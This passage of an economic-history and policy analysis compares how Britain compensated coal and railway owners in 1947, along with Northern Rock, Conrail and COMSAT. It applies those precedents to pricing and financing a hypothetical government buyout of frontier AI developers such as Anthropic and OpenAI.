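According to a Treasury minute of 1 January 1948, reprinted in Hansard (1948), section 16 of the Transport Act 1947 based compensation on the values listed in the Act's Fourth Schedule. Section 89 required payment in stock that the Treasury considered equal in value to the compensation, given the market price of government securities on the day of issue. The Treasury met this requirement with British Transport stock that paid 3 percent a year and was repayable at face value between 1978 and 1988. Railway owners, excluding London Transport, received £927,313,593 of this stock (Hansard,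 1966).

The best-known complaint about these terms assumed too low an interest rate. In November 1946 the MP Sir Waldron Smithers compared the £43 million a year that the government was paying the railways and London Transport under their wartime agreement with the £25.48 million a year that the new stock would yield (Hansard 1946). His figure assumed a rate of 2½ percent, which implies about £1,019 million of stock. At the 3 percent the Treasury eventually set, that stock would yield £30.6 million a year, so investors lost about 29 percent of their income rather than 41 percent.

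The wartime figure was also unusually good, because the government had guaranteed it. The Spectator, a weekly magazine whose investment columnist sided with the stockholders, gave the railways' earnings before the war. They make the terms look less harsh:

| Yearly income | Includes London Transport | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wartime payment from the government | yes | £43.0m |
| Compensation stock at the assumed 2½ percent | yes | £25.5m |
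| Compensation stock at the actual 3 percent | yes | £30.6m |
| Net revenue of the four main companies, 1937 | no | £37.0m |
| Net revenue of the four main companies, 1938 | no | £29.0m |
| Compensation stock at the actual 3 percent | no | £27.8m |

The columnist called 1938 a bad year for the railways. In effect, the government gave investors slightly less each year than they had received in 1938, but guaranteed that income for at least three decades.

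The Act fixed the value of the government bonds the stockholders received. When market interest rates on such bonds are higher, bonds of the same value pay more income, so the higher rate was not a concession to them.

### The same company under both rules

Ashdale, an invented company, owns some pits and a coke works in 1946. The pits earn £80,000 a year and the coke works £13,000. Ashdale has issued £300,000 of debentures, which trade at £110 per £100, and £1 million of ordinary shares, which trade at £40 per £100 because investors doubt that the profits will last.

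Under the coal rule, the district board values Ashdale's pits at ten times their annual earnings, or £800,000. The district has been allotted only 90 percent of its total valuation, so Ashdale receives £720,000 for the pits. It receives another £130,000 for the coke works, which brings its compensation to £850,000. If it repays the debentures at face value, £550,000 remains for the shareholders, or £55 a share.

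The railway rule bases compensation on the market price of the company's securities, so nobody has to value the pits. The debenture holders receive £330,000 and the shareholders £400,000, a total of £730,000. The shareholders get £15 a share less than under the coal rule. The debenture holders get £30,000 more because their bonds trade above face value.

Small changes can reverse the result. If the district board valued the neighbouring collieries more generously, so that every company got only 70 percent of its valuation, Ashdale's compensation would fall to £690,000 even though nothing about Ashdale had changed. Its shareholders would be left with £39 a share, slightly less than under the railway rule. If instead the shares had stood at £50 before the 1945 election, the railway rule would pay £50 a share, however far the price had fallen since.

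The rules also differ in when the owners can use the money. Railway investors have stock they can sell on the day of the takeover. Ashdale might wait five years under the coal rule, but for the first two years it collects £46,500 a year, half its old profit, compared with the £25,500 a year that £850,000 would earn at 3 percent interest.

Ashdale also shows why investors could lose so much income even under a rule that paid them the full market price. Its investors give up £93,000 a year in profit and receive £730,000 of government stock, which pays £21,900 a year in interest. The market put a much lower price on a pound of uncertain profit than on a pound of safe government interest, so exchanging one for the other at market prices leaves investors with the same wealth but much less income.

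### Confiscation or generosity

Railway investors mostly complained about income. An MP asked Barnes why they were doing so much worse than Bank of England shareholders, whom the same government had recently bought out with a guarantee of their old income. The Spectator's columnist admitted that recent buyers of railway shares had little to complain about in terms of capital, since most takeover prices were somewhat above the market price. But he accused the government of "foul play" for ignoring what the stockholders had been earning.

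Investors could freely sell the new stock, so those who wanted a higher income could buy shares in another risky business. That answers the complaint about income if the takeover prices were fair. The columnist thought they were unfair because governments had let road hauliers compete on unequal terms and had not let railway charges keep up with costs. Stock Exchange prices therefore reflected the results of bad policy, and the state was now buying at those prices.

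Labour's critics on the left thought that government policy had pushed prices up. The Communist MP Phil Piratin suggested that railway share prices had been artificially high in 1945 because the government controlled the companies. He had some reason to think so. Time's *United Kingdom Give and Take* reported that early in the war, speculators betting on a generous wartime agreement had added $400 million to the value of railway shares within weeks. The two sides disagreed about whether prices were too high or too low, but both were pointing out that the government's own decisions had helped to set the price it would pay. Using a valuation date before the election removed only the election's effect on that price.

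One Opposition amendment, recorded in Hansard, would have added the companies' net assets to the factors that counted towards the price, but the final Act kept to the scheduled prices. Barnes had already said in Hansard (1946) that he knew of no reliable estimate of what it would cost to replace the railways in their present condition. Critics also complained of inconsistency. One speaker pointed out that a firm with interchangeable wagons might get a worse price for those that carried iron ore than for those that carried coal (Hansard, 1946). Barnes replied to such comparisons only that the industries' circumstances were different.

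Crompton (1996), in *'A very poor bag of physical assets'*, rejects the charge that the terms amounted to "virtual confiscation". He accepts that the Second World War transformed railway finances, but argues that the industry's longer-term performance shows that its prospects and value were overestimated in 1947. His title echoes Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who called the railways "a very poor bag of assets" (quoted in Steamindex's *Background factors*). A related study, *'An awkward fence to cross'*, finds that between the wars the companies had issued too much capital and spent too little on their track and equipment, and couldn't have solved these problems under their existing ownership.

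Crompton's argument partly depends on hindsight. Investors in November 1946 could not know how the railways would perform in the 1950s, so a price that was fair then could still turn out too high. But studies of the interwar years support the same conclusion, and that evidence was available to buyers at the time. The state seems more likely to have overpaid than to have confiscated anything. It paid about 24 times the railways' guaranteed wartime income, compared with roughly 13 times recent profits for coal.

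By 1952 the cost had become a political problem. A Labour MP asked Winston Churchill, the Prime Minister, whether he thought his predecessors had paid too much, and Churchill declined to say (Hansard, 1952). The nationalised railways paid the interest on the stock, and the Chancellor refused to move that cost to the Treasury (Hansard, *Railway Stockholders Compensation*).

Coal caused the same quarrel, and most of the complaints came from the left. In 1947 Emrys Hughes, a Labour MP, cited a forecast that one large combine would receive £11 million, or £2 for every £1 share. Four years later he objected that preference shareholders in another company had got 22 shillings for every £1 (20 shillings) they had put in (Hansard, 1951). Neither comparison proves much, because a share's face value may be far from its actual value. Willie Gallacher, a Communist MP, said that the owners were better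 off than if they had kept their "semi-bankrupt industry". On the Conservative side, Brendan Bracken called the 1949 bill "petty and tardy justice". History Today's *Coal Industry Comes Under Public Ownership in Britain* confirms that many on Labour's left thought the pit owners had done too well.

### What happened to the stock

Railway investors who kept the government stock they received did badly, whether or not the original price was fair. The stock paid £3 a year on each £100 and would repay the £100 by July 1988. British prices rose more than tenfold between 1948 and 1988, so £100 repaid in 1988 bought less than £10 had in 1948.

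Rising interest rates hurt anyone who sold the stock before it was repaid, because nobody will pay £100 for an income of £3 a year when new bonds offer £5. With thirty years left to run, £100 of the stock would sell for about £69 at a market rate of 5 percent and about £44 at 8 percent. British rates rose far above 3 percent in the following decades.

The repayment terms made this worse. From 1978 the British Transport Commission, which had issued the stock, could repay it early. It would want to do so if interest rates had fallen below 3 percent, because it could then borrow more cheaply. If rates had risen, it could put off repayment for another ten years. Investors had no matching right to demand early repayment, so they bore most of the risk.

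The original holders could have avoided these losses by selling in January 1948, for roughly what the government said the stock was worth, and buying something that kept pace with prices. Those who lost most were probably cautious people who kept a government bond because it seemed safe.

The coal companies received much of their stock in the 1950s. The Treasury had to match the stock's value to the market on the day of issue, so a rise in interest rates before that day didn't hurt them. But the tribunal had fixed the global sum in 1946 money, so the later a company received its share, the less that share would buy. Only the interim payments made up for the difference.

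### How the owners responded

The coal owners stopped opposing nationalisation before they knew what they would be paid. In March 1945 Robert Foot, the chairman of the Mining Association, was still promoting his own plan to reorganise the industry, and the miners' union was responding with a demand for public ownership (Papers Past, *British Coal Industry*). On 19 July, after the general election vote but before the count, the owners backed a rival plan from the outgoing government that would have kept the mines in private hands (Papers Past, *Coal Industry*). Labour's victory was announced a week later. By 21 August the Lancashire and Cheshire owners had resolved to place themselves fully at the new government's disposal. Their resolution, printed in the Northern Advocate's *Coal Mine Control* (1945), begins by noting the government's decision to nationalise the mines and doesn't mention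 compensation.

The national body took the same position in December, when the government published its bill. The Evening Post reported that the owners still thought private enterprise was the best way to run the industry, but offered to help make the transfer smooth. They knew by then that a tribunal would set the price, though the award was still seven months away. In May 1946 the Opposition's spokesman in the House of Lords also accepted the principle of the bill, while doubting its wisdom. The companies kept fighting for years after the award, but those disputes were over their shares of the money.

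This order of events suggests that the election mattered most. Labour's large majority lowered the owners' acceptance price because it left them almost no chance of blocking the takeover, though they could still gain a great deal by arguing over compensation. The promise of an independent tribunal may have helped keep the owners cooperative after August 1945, but it can't explain why the Lancashire and Cheshire owners gave way that month.

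The industry's weakness probably helped too. Lord Jowitt told the Lords that the workforce had fallen from 1,172,000 in 1924 to 694,000 in 1945, yearly output had fallen from 267 million tons to 174 million, and exports of 70 million tons had disappeared. Young men were refusing to go down the pits. In the decade after the mid-1920s, productivity had risen by 14 percent in Britain and 81 percent in Germany's Ruhr coalfield. The owners therefore had less to lose from a sale than their past profits suggest, and they might not have been able to raise the money they needed to modernise.

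Railway investors, by contrast, protested more loudly once the government had named its price. The Spectator described a "powerful opposition" forming among large and small investors and hoped it would win a better price. Socialist Standard's *50 Years Ago* (1947), an unsympathetic account from January 1947, observed that stockholders were clamouring for more when they could have had much better terms in 1919. The investors' late campaign failed to change the pricing rule. Parliament passed the Act in 1947 and the takeover went ahead on schedule.

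Neither case is good evidence that compensation persuades owners to consent. The coal owners gave in before they had seen an offer, and the railway investors objected to theirs. Crompton's work explains why the railway terms may have been better than their critics claimed, but not why the opposition failed. The steel companies, which had a more profitable industry to defend, fought the same government much harder.

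## Pricing and financing a buyout of frontier AI companies

At the latest share prices, buying Anthropic and OpenAI outright in early December 2026 would cost about $3.45 trillion. Adding xAI and Google's AI research and chip business would raise the total to roughly $4.6 trillion. Britain valued its coal mines by expected profit and its railways by share prices. Those two methods would give very different results for these AI companies, because investors are paying for profits that the companies might earn years from now.

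### What the developers are worth

Anthropic is the easiest to value, because its shares trade on the stock market. They rose from the $83 offer price to $97.17 by the end of their first day in November, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By 4 December they were 45 percent above the offer price (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). That is about $120 a share, or nearly $2.2 trillion for the company. The first-day value rises to $1.8 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO*, 2026). A buyer of the whole company would have to pay for most of those extra shares as well.

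OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so its latest price comes from a funding round. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that investors wired $11 billion in early November. The new valuation is nearly 50 percent higher than the $852 billion of March 2026, but it may be too high. Forlini writes that OpenAI has struggled to complete the round, even after lowering the valuation it was asking for. Investors who bought less than 1 percent of the company set the price for all of it, and investors in private rounds often get protections that ordinary shareholders lack.

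The other leading developers belong to larger companies. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). That figure may now be far too low. In the third quarter, the AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). If a dollar of revenue is worth the same in every segment, AI accounts for about $1 trillion of SpaceX's $1.95 trillion market value. But the segment includes the social network X and computing that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google, so only part of it is frontier development.

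Google DeepMind has no market price. In September 2025, analysts at the investment bank D.A. Davidson estimated that DeepMind and Google's AI chip business could together be worth $900 billion if Google spun them off, according to Invezz's *Google’s TPU business seen as $900B opportunity amid growing AI demand* (2025). That estimate is more than a year old and includes the chip business, which the joint project might not want.

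| Developer | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $2.2tn | share price, 4 December 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1.25tn | funding round, November 2026 |
| xAI | $0.25tn | sale to SpaceX, February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind and AI chips | up to $0.9tn | analysts' estimate, September 2025 |

The $4.6 trillion total excludes Meta, Amazon, every Chinese developer and any premium. Buyers of listed companies commonly pay 20 to 40 percent more than the market price, and a 30 percent premium on Anthropic alone would add about $650 billion. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, expects shareholders in a forced sale to go to court over the price.

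### The whole firm or only its frontier business

The larger version of Larkfield would cost $700 billion for its frontier business alone or $1,000 billion for the whole firm. A project that bought the whole firm could then sell the ordinary products business. If that business sold for $300 billion, the net cost would be the same as buying the frontier business alone, but if it sold for only $200 billion, the project would bear a $100 billion loss on the sale.

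A buyer of a whole firm also gets its cash. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reports that Anthropic raised about $107 billion in November from its public offering and a private sale (*OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力*, 2026). If most of that money is still there, the net cost of buying both companies is closer to $3.2 trillion than to $3.45 trillion.

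The buyer would also take on the firm's spending commitments. Deutscher notes that OpenAI had committed to more than $665 billion of chips and data centres by July, and that Anthropic has promised Amazon and Google at least $231 billion. Share prices already reflect these costs, but investors assume the companies will use the computing to make money. A project that planned to train slowly might not need it. If the project could neither use nor resell half of what OpenAI has ordered, it would waste more than $330 billion on top of the purchase price.

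If the project bought only the frontier business, the seller would keep its cloud contracts unless the deal transferred them. A seller that had stopped building frontier models might be unable to pay, so the cloud companies would probably insist that the project take over the contracts.

### Why profits are a poor guide

A coal-style valuation multiplies yearly profit, so it can't be used for OpenAI, which has none. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

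Anthropic is profitable. CFi.CN reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, equivalent to roughly $10 billion of profit a year. At 13 times annual profit, about the multiple the coal companies received, Anthropic would be worth $133 billion, or 6 percent of its market value.

Growth explains most of the gap. Deutscher reports that Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was up 1,127 percent from a year earlier, so the company took in only about $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Any rule based on average profit over several past years would mostly measure a much smaller company. Companies also record the cost of training a new model as an expense, although the model may bring in most of its revenue later.

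A valuer could forecast future profits instead, but the result would depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. Suppose Anthropic earns nothing for five years and $300 billion a year after that. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those profits are worth about $1.9 trillion today, but at 15 percent they are worth about $1 trillion. Both rates are defensible for such a risky business, and the $300 billion is also a guess about what AI will be able to do.

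Valuing companies by their revenue works even if they lose money, but the buyer must still choose a multiple. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* calculated that investors were paying 66 times yearly revenue for xAI, 25 times for OpenAI and 19 times for Anthropic. Those multiples would value Anthropic, whose current revenue is about $68 billion a year, at anywhere from $1.3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. A revenue rule would also favour companies that count revenue more generously. CFi.CN attributes part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI to differences in how the two count sales made through cloud providers.

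### Share prices and the choice of date

If a buyout is based on share prices, officials can rely on investors' forecasts instead of making their own. But share prices move so fast that the valuation date can matter more than any other term. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that private trades in July 2026 implied values of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI. A law that used July's prices would pay Anthropic's owners about $1 trillion less than one that used December's. The time of day matters too, since Anthropic's value fell by about $260 billion between the opening price and the close on its first day of trading.

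Britain's railway rule dealt with this by averaging prices over several days or months, but by early December Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks. The July figure is a poor substitute, because Dina found that almost nobody was willing to sell at that price.

A bigger difficulty is that investors also forecast what governments will do. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance of a ban and expect no compensation. Larkfield's shares would then be worth

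0.8 × $1,000 billion + 0.2 × $300 billion = $860 billion

If the government then bought Larkfield at the market price, it would save $140 billion only because investors had expected to be treated badly.

A firm promise to buy at the market price would help. If investors fully believed it, a ban would no longer cost them anything, and the price would stay close to $1,000 billion. Slight doubts about the promise can do a surprising amount of damage, however. Let V be Larkfield's value without a ban, p the chance of a ban, and k the fraction of the market price that investors expect to receive. The price P then has to satisfy

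P = (1 − p)V + pkP, which gives P = (1 − p)V ÷ (1 − pk)

If investors expect a buyout at 90 percent of the market price, Larkfield is worth $909 billion when the chance of a ban is one half and $526 billion when the chance is 90 percent. By then the price has fallen by almost half, though investors expected to lose only a tenth, because each fall in the price also lowers what they expect to be paid. A government that waits until the ban is nearly certain before fixing the price would get the company cheaply, and the owners would have good reason to call that unfair.

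The obvious remedy, a valuation date before anybody knew of the plan, may not be available for frontier AI. Researchers have published designs for a joint project since 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists Senator Sanders's stock-transfer bill among several proposals for public stakes in AI companies. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, has predicted full nationalisation of the frontier developers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Any price from 2026 probably includes some allowance for state action, though nobody can say how much.

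The drawback of an old date is that the price ignores everything that happens to the business afterwards. Officials could partly correct for this by adjusting the old price in line with a broad share index. If Larkfield was worth $1,000 billion on the chosen date and the index had since fallen by 10 percent, they would pay $900 billion. An index of AI shares would follow Larkfield's business more closely, but the ban itself would lower that index.

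Investors' expectations of government help raise the price of a buyout. Suppose Larkfield has a 10 percent chance of running out of money, and investors think the government would then rescue it on terms that left shareholders with $400 billion. This adds $40 billion to Larkfield's market value, so a government that bought the company at the market price would pay $40 billion more because investors expected it to step in.

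### Value that depends on government favour

Governments can change a developer's value without changing who owns it. In June 2026 the United States put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* observed that it is hard to take a company public at nearly $1 trillion while one of its key products is off the market. If the US government had been buying Anthropic and the valuation date had fallen then, its own export controls would have lowered the price.

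Legislators can also tell the valuer what to assume about government help, which can reduce an award to nothing. Britain set such assumptions when it nationalised Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in February 2008. Northern Rock had funded much of its lending by borrowing in wholesale money markets, which froze in August 2007. The Bank of England then lent it over £20 billion, repayable on demand. The law required the valuer to assume that this support had been withdrawn, that the Bank of England would provide none in future, and that Northern Rock was no longer a going concern.

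A hypothetical bank shows why these assumptions mattered so much. It has £100 billion of sound mortgages and £97 billion of debts, so its shares appear to be worth £3 billion. If the lenders want their money back at once, the bank has to sell the mortgages quickly, and a discount of only 3 percent wipes out the shareholders, even if every borrower would eventually have repaid.

Northern Rock's former shareholders challenged the rules in the High Court in *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009). They argued that the bank had been a going concern, with a strong mortgage book and more assets than liabilities, and that the government had designed the assumptions so that it would profit. The Treasury replied that the assumptions were fair in the circumstances. The court quoted a 1993 lecture by Eddie George, then Governor of the Bank of England, who said that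 central banks were not in the business of subsidising private shareholders and would try to make them bear the first losses. The two largest claimants were investment funds that had bought their shares after the rescue began, but about 150,000 small shareholders also lost out.

The shareholders lost the case and a later appeal, and the valuer set their compensation at zero. The shares had last traded at 90 pence, which valued the bank at about £380 million.

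A law on AI developers could use the same device. Suppose that $80 billion of Larkfield's $1,000 billion value comes from government contracts and $170 billion from foreign sales that need official permission. A valuer who had to assume that both would disappear would value the company at $750 billion. American courts have accepted some similar reasoning. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the government could take part of a ranch without paying for the value that grazing permits on nearby federal land had added to it.

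Northern Rock is a weaker precedent for the rest of Larkfield's value, because the bank's shareholders depended on public loans they had no right to, whereas Larkfield needs no loan and would keep most of its value if the government left it alone. If the law required the valuer to assume that frontier training would be illegal anyway, the price would fall to $300 billion, but only because the valuation would leave out the loss that the law was supposed to compensate.

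The comparison would fit better if a developer ran out of money. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, so its $130 billion would last about three years at that rate. If investors refused to put in more and the government lent OpenAI enough to survive, the case for excluding that help from a later valuation would be much stronger.

### The legal minimum in the United States

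Under American law, the government might owe anything from nothing to the full market price. If it seized Anthropic's shares, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay just compensation, which courts usually take to mean market value on the day of the taking. Porcaro argues that the bill could still be well below the company's stock-market valuation. A ban that left the shares with their owners might cost the government nothing. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when the state prohibited alcohol. Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts have weighed the owner's loss, the expectations behind the owner's investment and the character of the government's action. An excluded firm would have a strong argument about the size of its loss but a weaker one about expectations, at least in the case of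 Anthropic, whose filing warned investors about the regulatory risk, as Stanciuc reported. No American court has ruled on a ban resembling this one, so a government couldn't safely budget for either extreme.

### Borrowing the money

A $3 trillion bond issue at 4.5 percent would cost $135 billion a year in interest. Both figures are assumptions. At December's prices, $3 trillion would no longer buy even Anthropic and OpenAI. The 4.5 percent rate is roughly what the US government has paid on long-term bonds in recent years. The table shows the yearly interest at that rate and at higher and lower rates.

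| Purchase | Price | At 4% | At 4.5% | At 5.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier estimate | $3.0tn | $120bn | $135bn | $165bn |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $3.45tn | $138bn | $155bn | $190bn |
| All four developers | $4.6tn | $184bn | $207bn | $253bn |

Buying the four developers would cost about 14 percent of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion a year, and interest at 4.5 percent would take about 0.65 percent of GDP annually. Britain spent proportionally more on its nationalizations of 1945–51, which cost roughly £2.6 billion, or a little over a fifth of its GDP. Coal and the main-line railways together accounted for about £1.24 billion of that, around a tenth of British GDP in 1948. The rest went on electricity, gas, steel, the Bank of England and other purchases.

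The British purchases were easier to finance because the businesses earned enough to pay most of the interest. Even in the poor year of 1938, the railways had earned slightly more than the interest on their new stock. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. The annual interest on their purchase price would be $155 billion, which is more than their entire revenue, and they would still have to pay for chips. Revenue may grow quickly enough to close the gap, but a project that held back its models for safety reasons would give up some of that growth.

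The government could give bonds directly to the owners, as Britain did, to avoid finding buyers for $4.6 trillion of new debt all at once. But many owners would then sell the bonds to invest in something else, and heavy selling would push interest rates up. The federal government already owes outside investors about $30 trillion. If the new bonds raised its borrowing costs by a quarter of a percentage point, annual interest on that existing debt would eventually rise by about $75 billion as it came due and was refinanced.

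The US government would recover part of the buyout's cost through taxes. Amazon paid about $18 billion for Anthropic shares now worth about $233 billion. If it sold them at that price, the 21 percent federal corporate tax on its gain would come to about $45 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity and would probably owe little or nothing. The Treasury would also have collected some of this revenue eventually without a buyout. Other members of the joint project could share the cost, though they might object to paying American shareholders while the United States collected the tax.

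### Payments that depend on what happens later

When two sides disagree about what a business is worth, they can make part of the price a contingent payment, whose size depends on a later event. The US government used contingent payments in the 1970s, when Congress created a company, Conrail, to take over the lines of Penn Central and other bankrupt railways in the north-east. Federal planners valued the lines at hundreds of millions of dollars if sold off piecemeal, while the bankrupt companies wanted billions. Nobody knew whether the Conrail shares the companies were receiving would ever be worth anything.

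Along with the shares, the companies received "certificates of value" backed by the federal government and redeemable by the end of 1987. Each certificate paid

liquidation value, as fixed by a special court, + 8 percent yearly interest − value of the Conrail shares and other benefits received

Suppose the court found that a company's lines had been worth $1 billion, and the certificate came due after five years. With interest, the company would be entitled to $1.47 billion. If its Conrail shares were worth $200 million, the certificate would pay $1.27 billion. If the shares were worth $1.5 billion, the certificate would pay nothing. The government could therefore take the lines in 1976 and determine their price later. Conrail lost a lot of money in its early years, and the government eventually paid Penn Central about $2.1 billion, including interest, in a settlement.

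A certificate like this protects owners who fear that the shares they receive will be worthless. The owners of an AI developer may worry more about selling too cheaply. Suppose Larkfield's owners think its frontier business is worth $1,000 billion and officials think it is worth $400 billion. The project could pay $400 billion at once, plus 10 percent of its own yearly revenue above $200 billion for 15 years. The owners expect the project to take in $1,000 billion a year, so they expect an extra $80 billion annually, worth about $608 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate. The officials expect revenue to stay below $200 billion and so expect to pay nothing extra, which means both sides can accept the deal without agreeing on how much the project will take in.

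However, the project would largely control its own revenue, a problem that private companies have fought over. When the drug company Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011, it promised the sellers extra payments if a multiple sclerosis drug did well. They later accused Sanofi of not trying hard enough to sell it, and Sanofi settled for $315 million. A joint project that slowed down for safety reasons would face similar accusations, and Larkfield's former owners would gain financially if the project went faster.

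Governments could instead tie the payment to the length of the ban, for example by paying Larkfield $50 billion for each year of it. A three-year ban would cost $150 billion, and a permanent one would be worth about $500 billion to the owners at the same discount rate. The owners would gain nothing from a faster project, but the governments would save $50 billion for each year they cut from the ban, whether or not that was safe.

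## COMSAT: giving incumbent carriers half of a chartered monopoly

A government can offer its opponents part of the new enterprise instead of buying them out. The United States did something like this in 1962, when Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) and reserved half of its stock for the country's telephone and telegraph companies. COMSAT was a chartered monopoly, meaning that a statute gave it the sole right to own and run the American part of a worldwide satellite system.

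The telephone and telegraph companies, called common carriers because they must serve every customer on published terms, kept their cables and radio links after 1962. The largest, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), became COMSAT's biggest shareholder and one of its main customers, while still owning the undersea cables that satellites might replace.

### Why Congress would not leave satellites to AT&T

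AT&T could probably have built a satellite system by itself. As the economist Harvey Levin explains in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (1965), it had the money, the laboratories and a near-monopoly of overseas telephone calls. In July 1961 it signed an agreement with NASA, the American space agency, to launch experimental satellites, and the first, Telstar, was launched a year later. Early estimates put the cost of a global system at $400–500 million. AT&T could afford that, since it and the British Post Office expected to spend about $363 million on new undersea cables between 1963 and 1965 alone.

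Whoever built the first satellite system would probably have no competitor for years, because a second system would have almost nothing to carry. According to a 1960 forecast, twenty low-orbit satellites could carry about 7,800 telephone calls at once by 1970, when the whole world would need at most 4,650 channels.

Many in Congress didn't want AT&T to hold that position. Taxpayers had paid for the rockets, and it seemed wrong for one company to collect the gains. Eight other American carriers handled overseas telegrams and similar traffic, and already had to rent space on AT&T's cables. Western Union, one of the largest, feared that AT&T would send so much traffic through its own ground stations that nobody else's could compete. About sixty equipment manufacturers worried that AT&T would buy from its own factories. In theory the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the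 carriers, could have prevented such abuses, but critics had little faith in it. Some also disliked having a single giant company represent the United States abroad.

Nobody in Congress formally proposed giving the system to AT&T alone. AT&T itself backed a consortium of all the international carriers. Levin suspects it wanted to avoid a straight choice between AT&T and the government because it might have lost.

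### Three plans and a filibuster

Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate's space committee, introduced a bill in early 1962 that would have let only carriers own the satellite system. A small group of experienced owners would have been easy to manage. They could also have spread the cost over their domestic and overseas customers, while a newcomer with only overseas customters might have had to charge more than those customers would pay. The drawback was that a cheap satellite service would hurt the owners' existing cable and radio businesses.

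Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted a government corporation to build the system and rent out its channels. Under a milder version, the government would have owned only the satellites, and private contractors would have run them for a fee and built their own ground stations. Supporters compared satellites to roads, which the state usually provides and private hauliers use. A public owner would also have had no cables to protect. Opponents replied that public ownership would be slower, discourage private research, and make it easier for the government to take over more of the industry. They also expected the system to lose money for years and preferred that private investors bear the losses. Levin thinks several of these claims were still in dispute when Congress decided. The government had plenty of know-how, and only it could launch the satellites.

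President Kennedy's administration proposed a private company open to the public as well as the carriers, and negotiations with Kerr's side produced the even split. Another idea before Congress was a company closed to every carrier and equipment maker, which would have had the least reason to hold satellites back. But the carriers and manufacturers had the expertise and the capital, and Congress wanted a system before the Soviet Union could build one.

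Congress therefore gave the carriers half of COMSAT mainly because it wanted their help, and hardly at all to compensate them for lost business. Their political strength also mattered; Levin describes the result as a compromise with "existing power realities".

Kefauver and several other liberal Democrats thought even half was a giveaway, and in the summer of 1962 they blocked the bill with a filibuster. On 14 August the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate, the first time it had stopped a filibuster since 1927. It passed the bill three days later, and Kennedy signed it on 31 August.

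The hardest fight came from people who thought the carriers were getting too much. AT&T had failed to get a satellite system owned only by carriers, but it had little reason to go on fighting because half of a private company was much better for it than the public corporation Kefauver wanted.

### Half the shares and six seats

COMSAT sold its shares on 2 June 1964. According to COMSAT's tenth-anniversary history, it issued 10 million shares at $20 each and raised about $196 million after costs. Half the shares went to the public, through 385 underwriting firms, and the other half to 163 carriers that the FCC had approved as shareholders. On the first day, investors asked for more shares than were available.

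Time reported that AT&T was "pleasantly surprised" by its allotment of 2,895,750 shares, although that was only two-thirds of its bid. It had apparently wanted about 4.3 million shares, or 43 percent of the company. The carriers together had asked for more than their half, so COMSAT's temporary board cut AT&T's order under an FCC formula. The table uses the percentages that Levin took from COMSAT's prospectus.

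| Holder | Share of COMSAT | Share of the carriers' half | Amount paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AT&T | 29% | 58% | $58m |
| International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) | 10.5% | 21% | $21m |
| General Telephone & Electronics | 3.5% | 7% | $7m |
| RCA Communications | 2.5% | 5% | $5m |
| 159 other carriers | 4.5% | 9% | $9m |
| Public | 50% | none | $100m |

The carriers paid the same price as everybody else, so the government gave them only a right to take part. The financial value of that right was the number of reserved shares multiplied by the difference between a share's true value and its price. If a COMSAT share was worth $25 on the day of the sale, AT&T's right to buy at $20 was worth about $14.5 million. If a share was worth $20, the right was worth nothing apart from the board seats that came with it. The heavy demand suggests that $20 was somewhat low.

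COMSAT also declared no dividend until 1970, six years after the sale. By early 1973 it was paying 14 cents a share each quarter, which gave AT&T about $1.6 million a year, or less than 3 percent of what it had spent. A shareholder could make much more if the share price rose, but an excluded firm could not have paid its staff and debts from the dividends.

The board had 15 members. The carriers elected six, the public shareholders elected six, and the President of the United States appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three of the carriers' six. Without that limit, AT&T's 58 percent of the carriers' shares might have given it all six. Even voting together, the six carrier directors could be outvoted by the other nine. The Act also barred any shareholder other than a carrier from owning more than 10 percent of the company, and the temporary board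 lowered that limit to 1 percent for the first sale. As a result, most of AT&T's fellow shareholders had small stakes, and more than 130,000 individuals owned shares.

The carriers' first six directors took their seats in September 1964. One was James Dingman of AT&T, who had presented his company's case to Congress during the ownership debate. Another was the president of Hawaiian Telephone, which depended on overseas links.

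### Whether AT&T protected its cables

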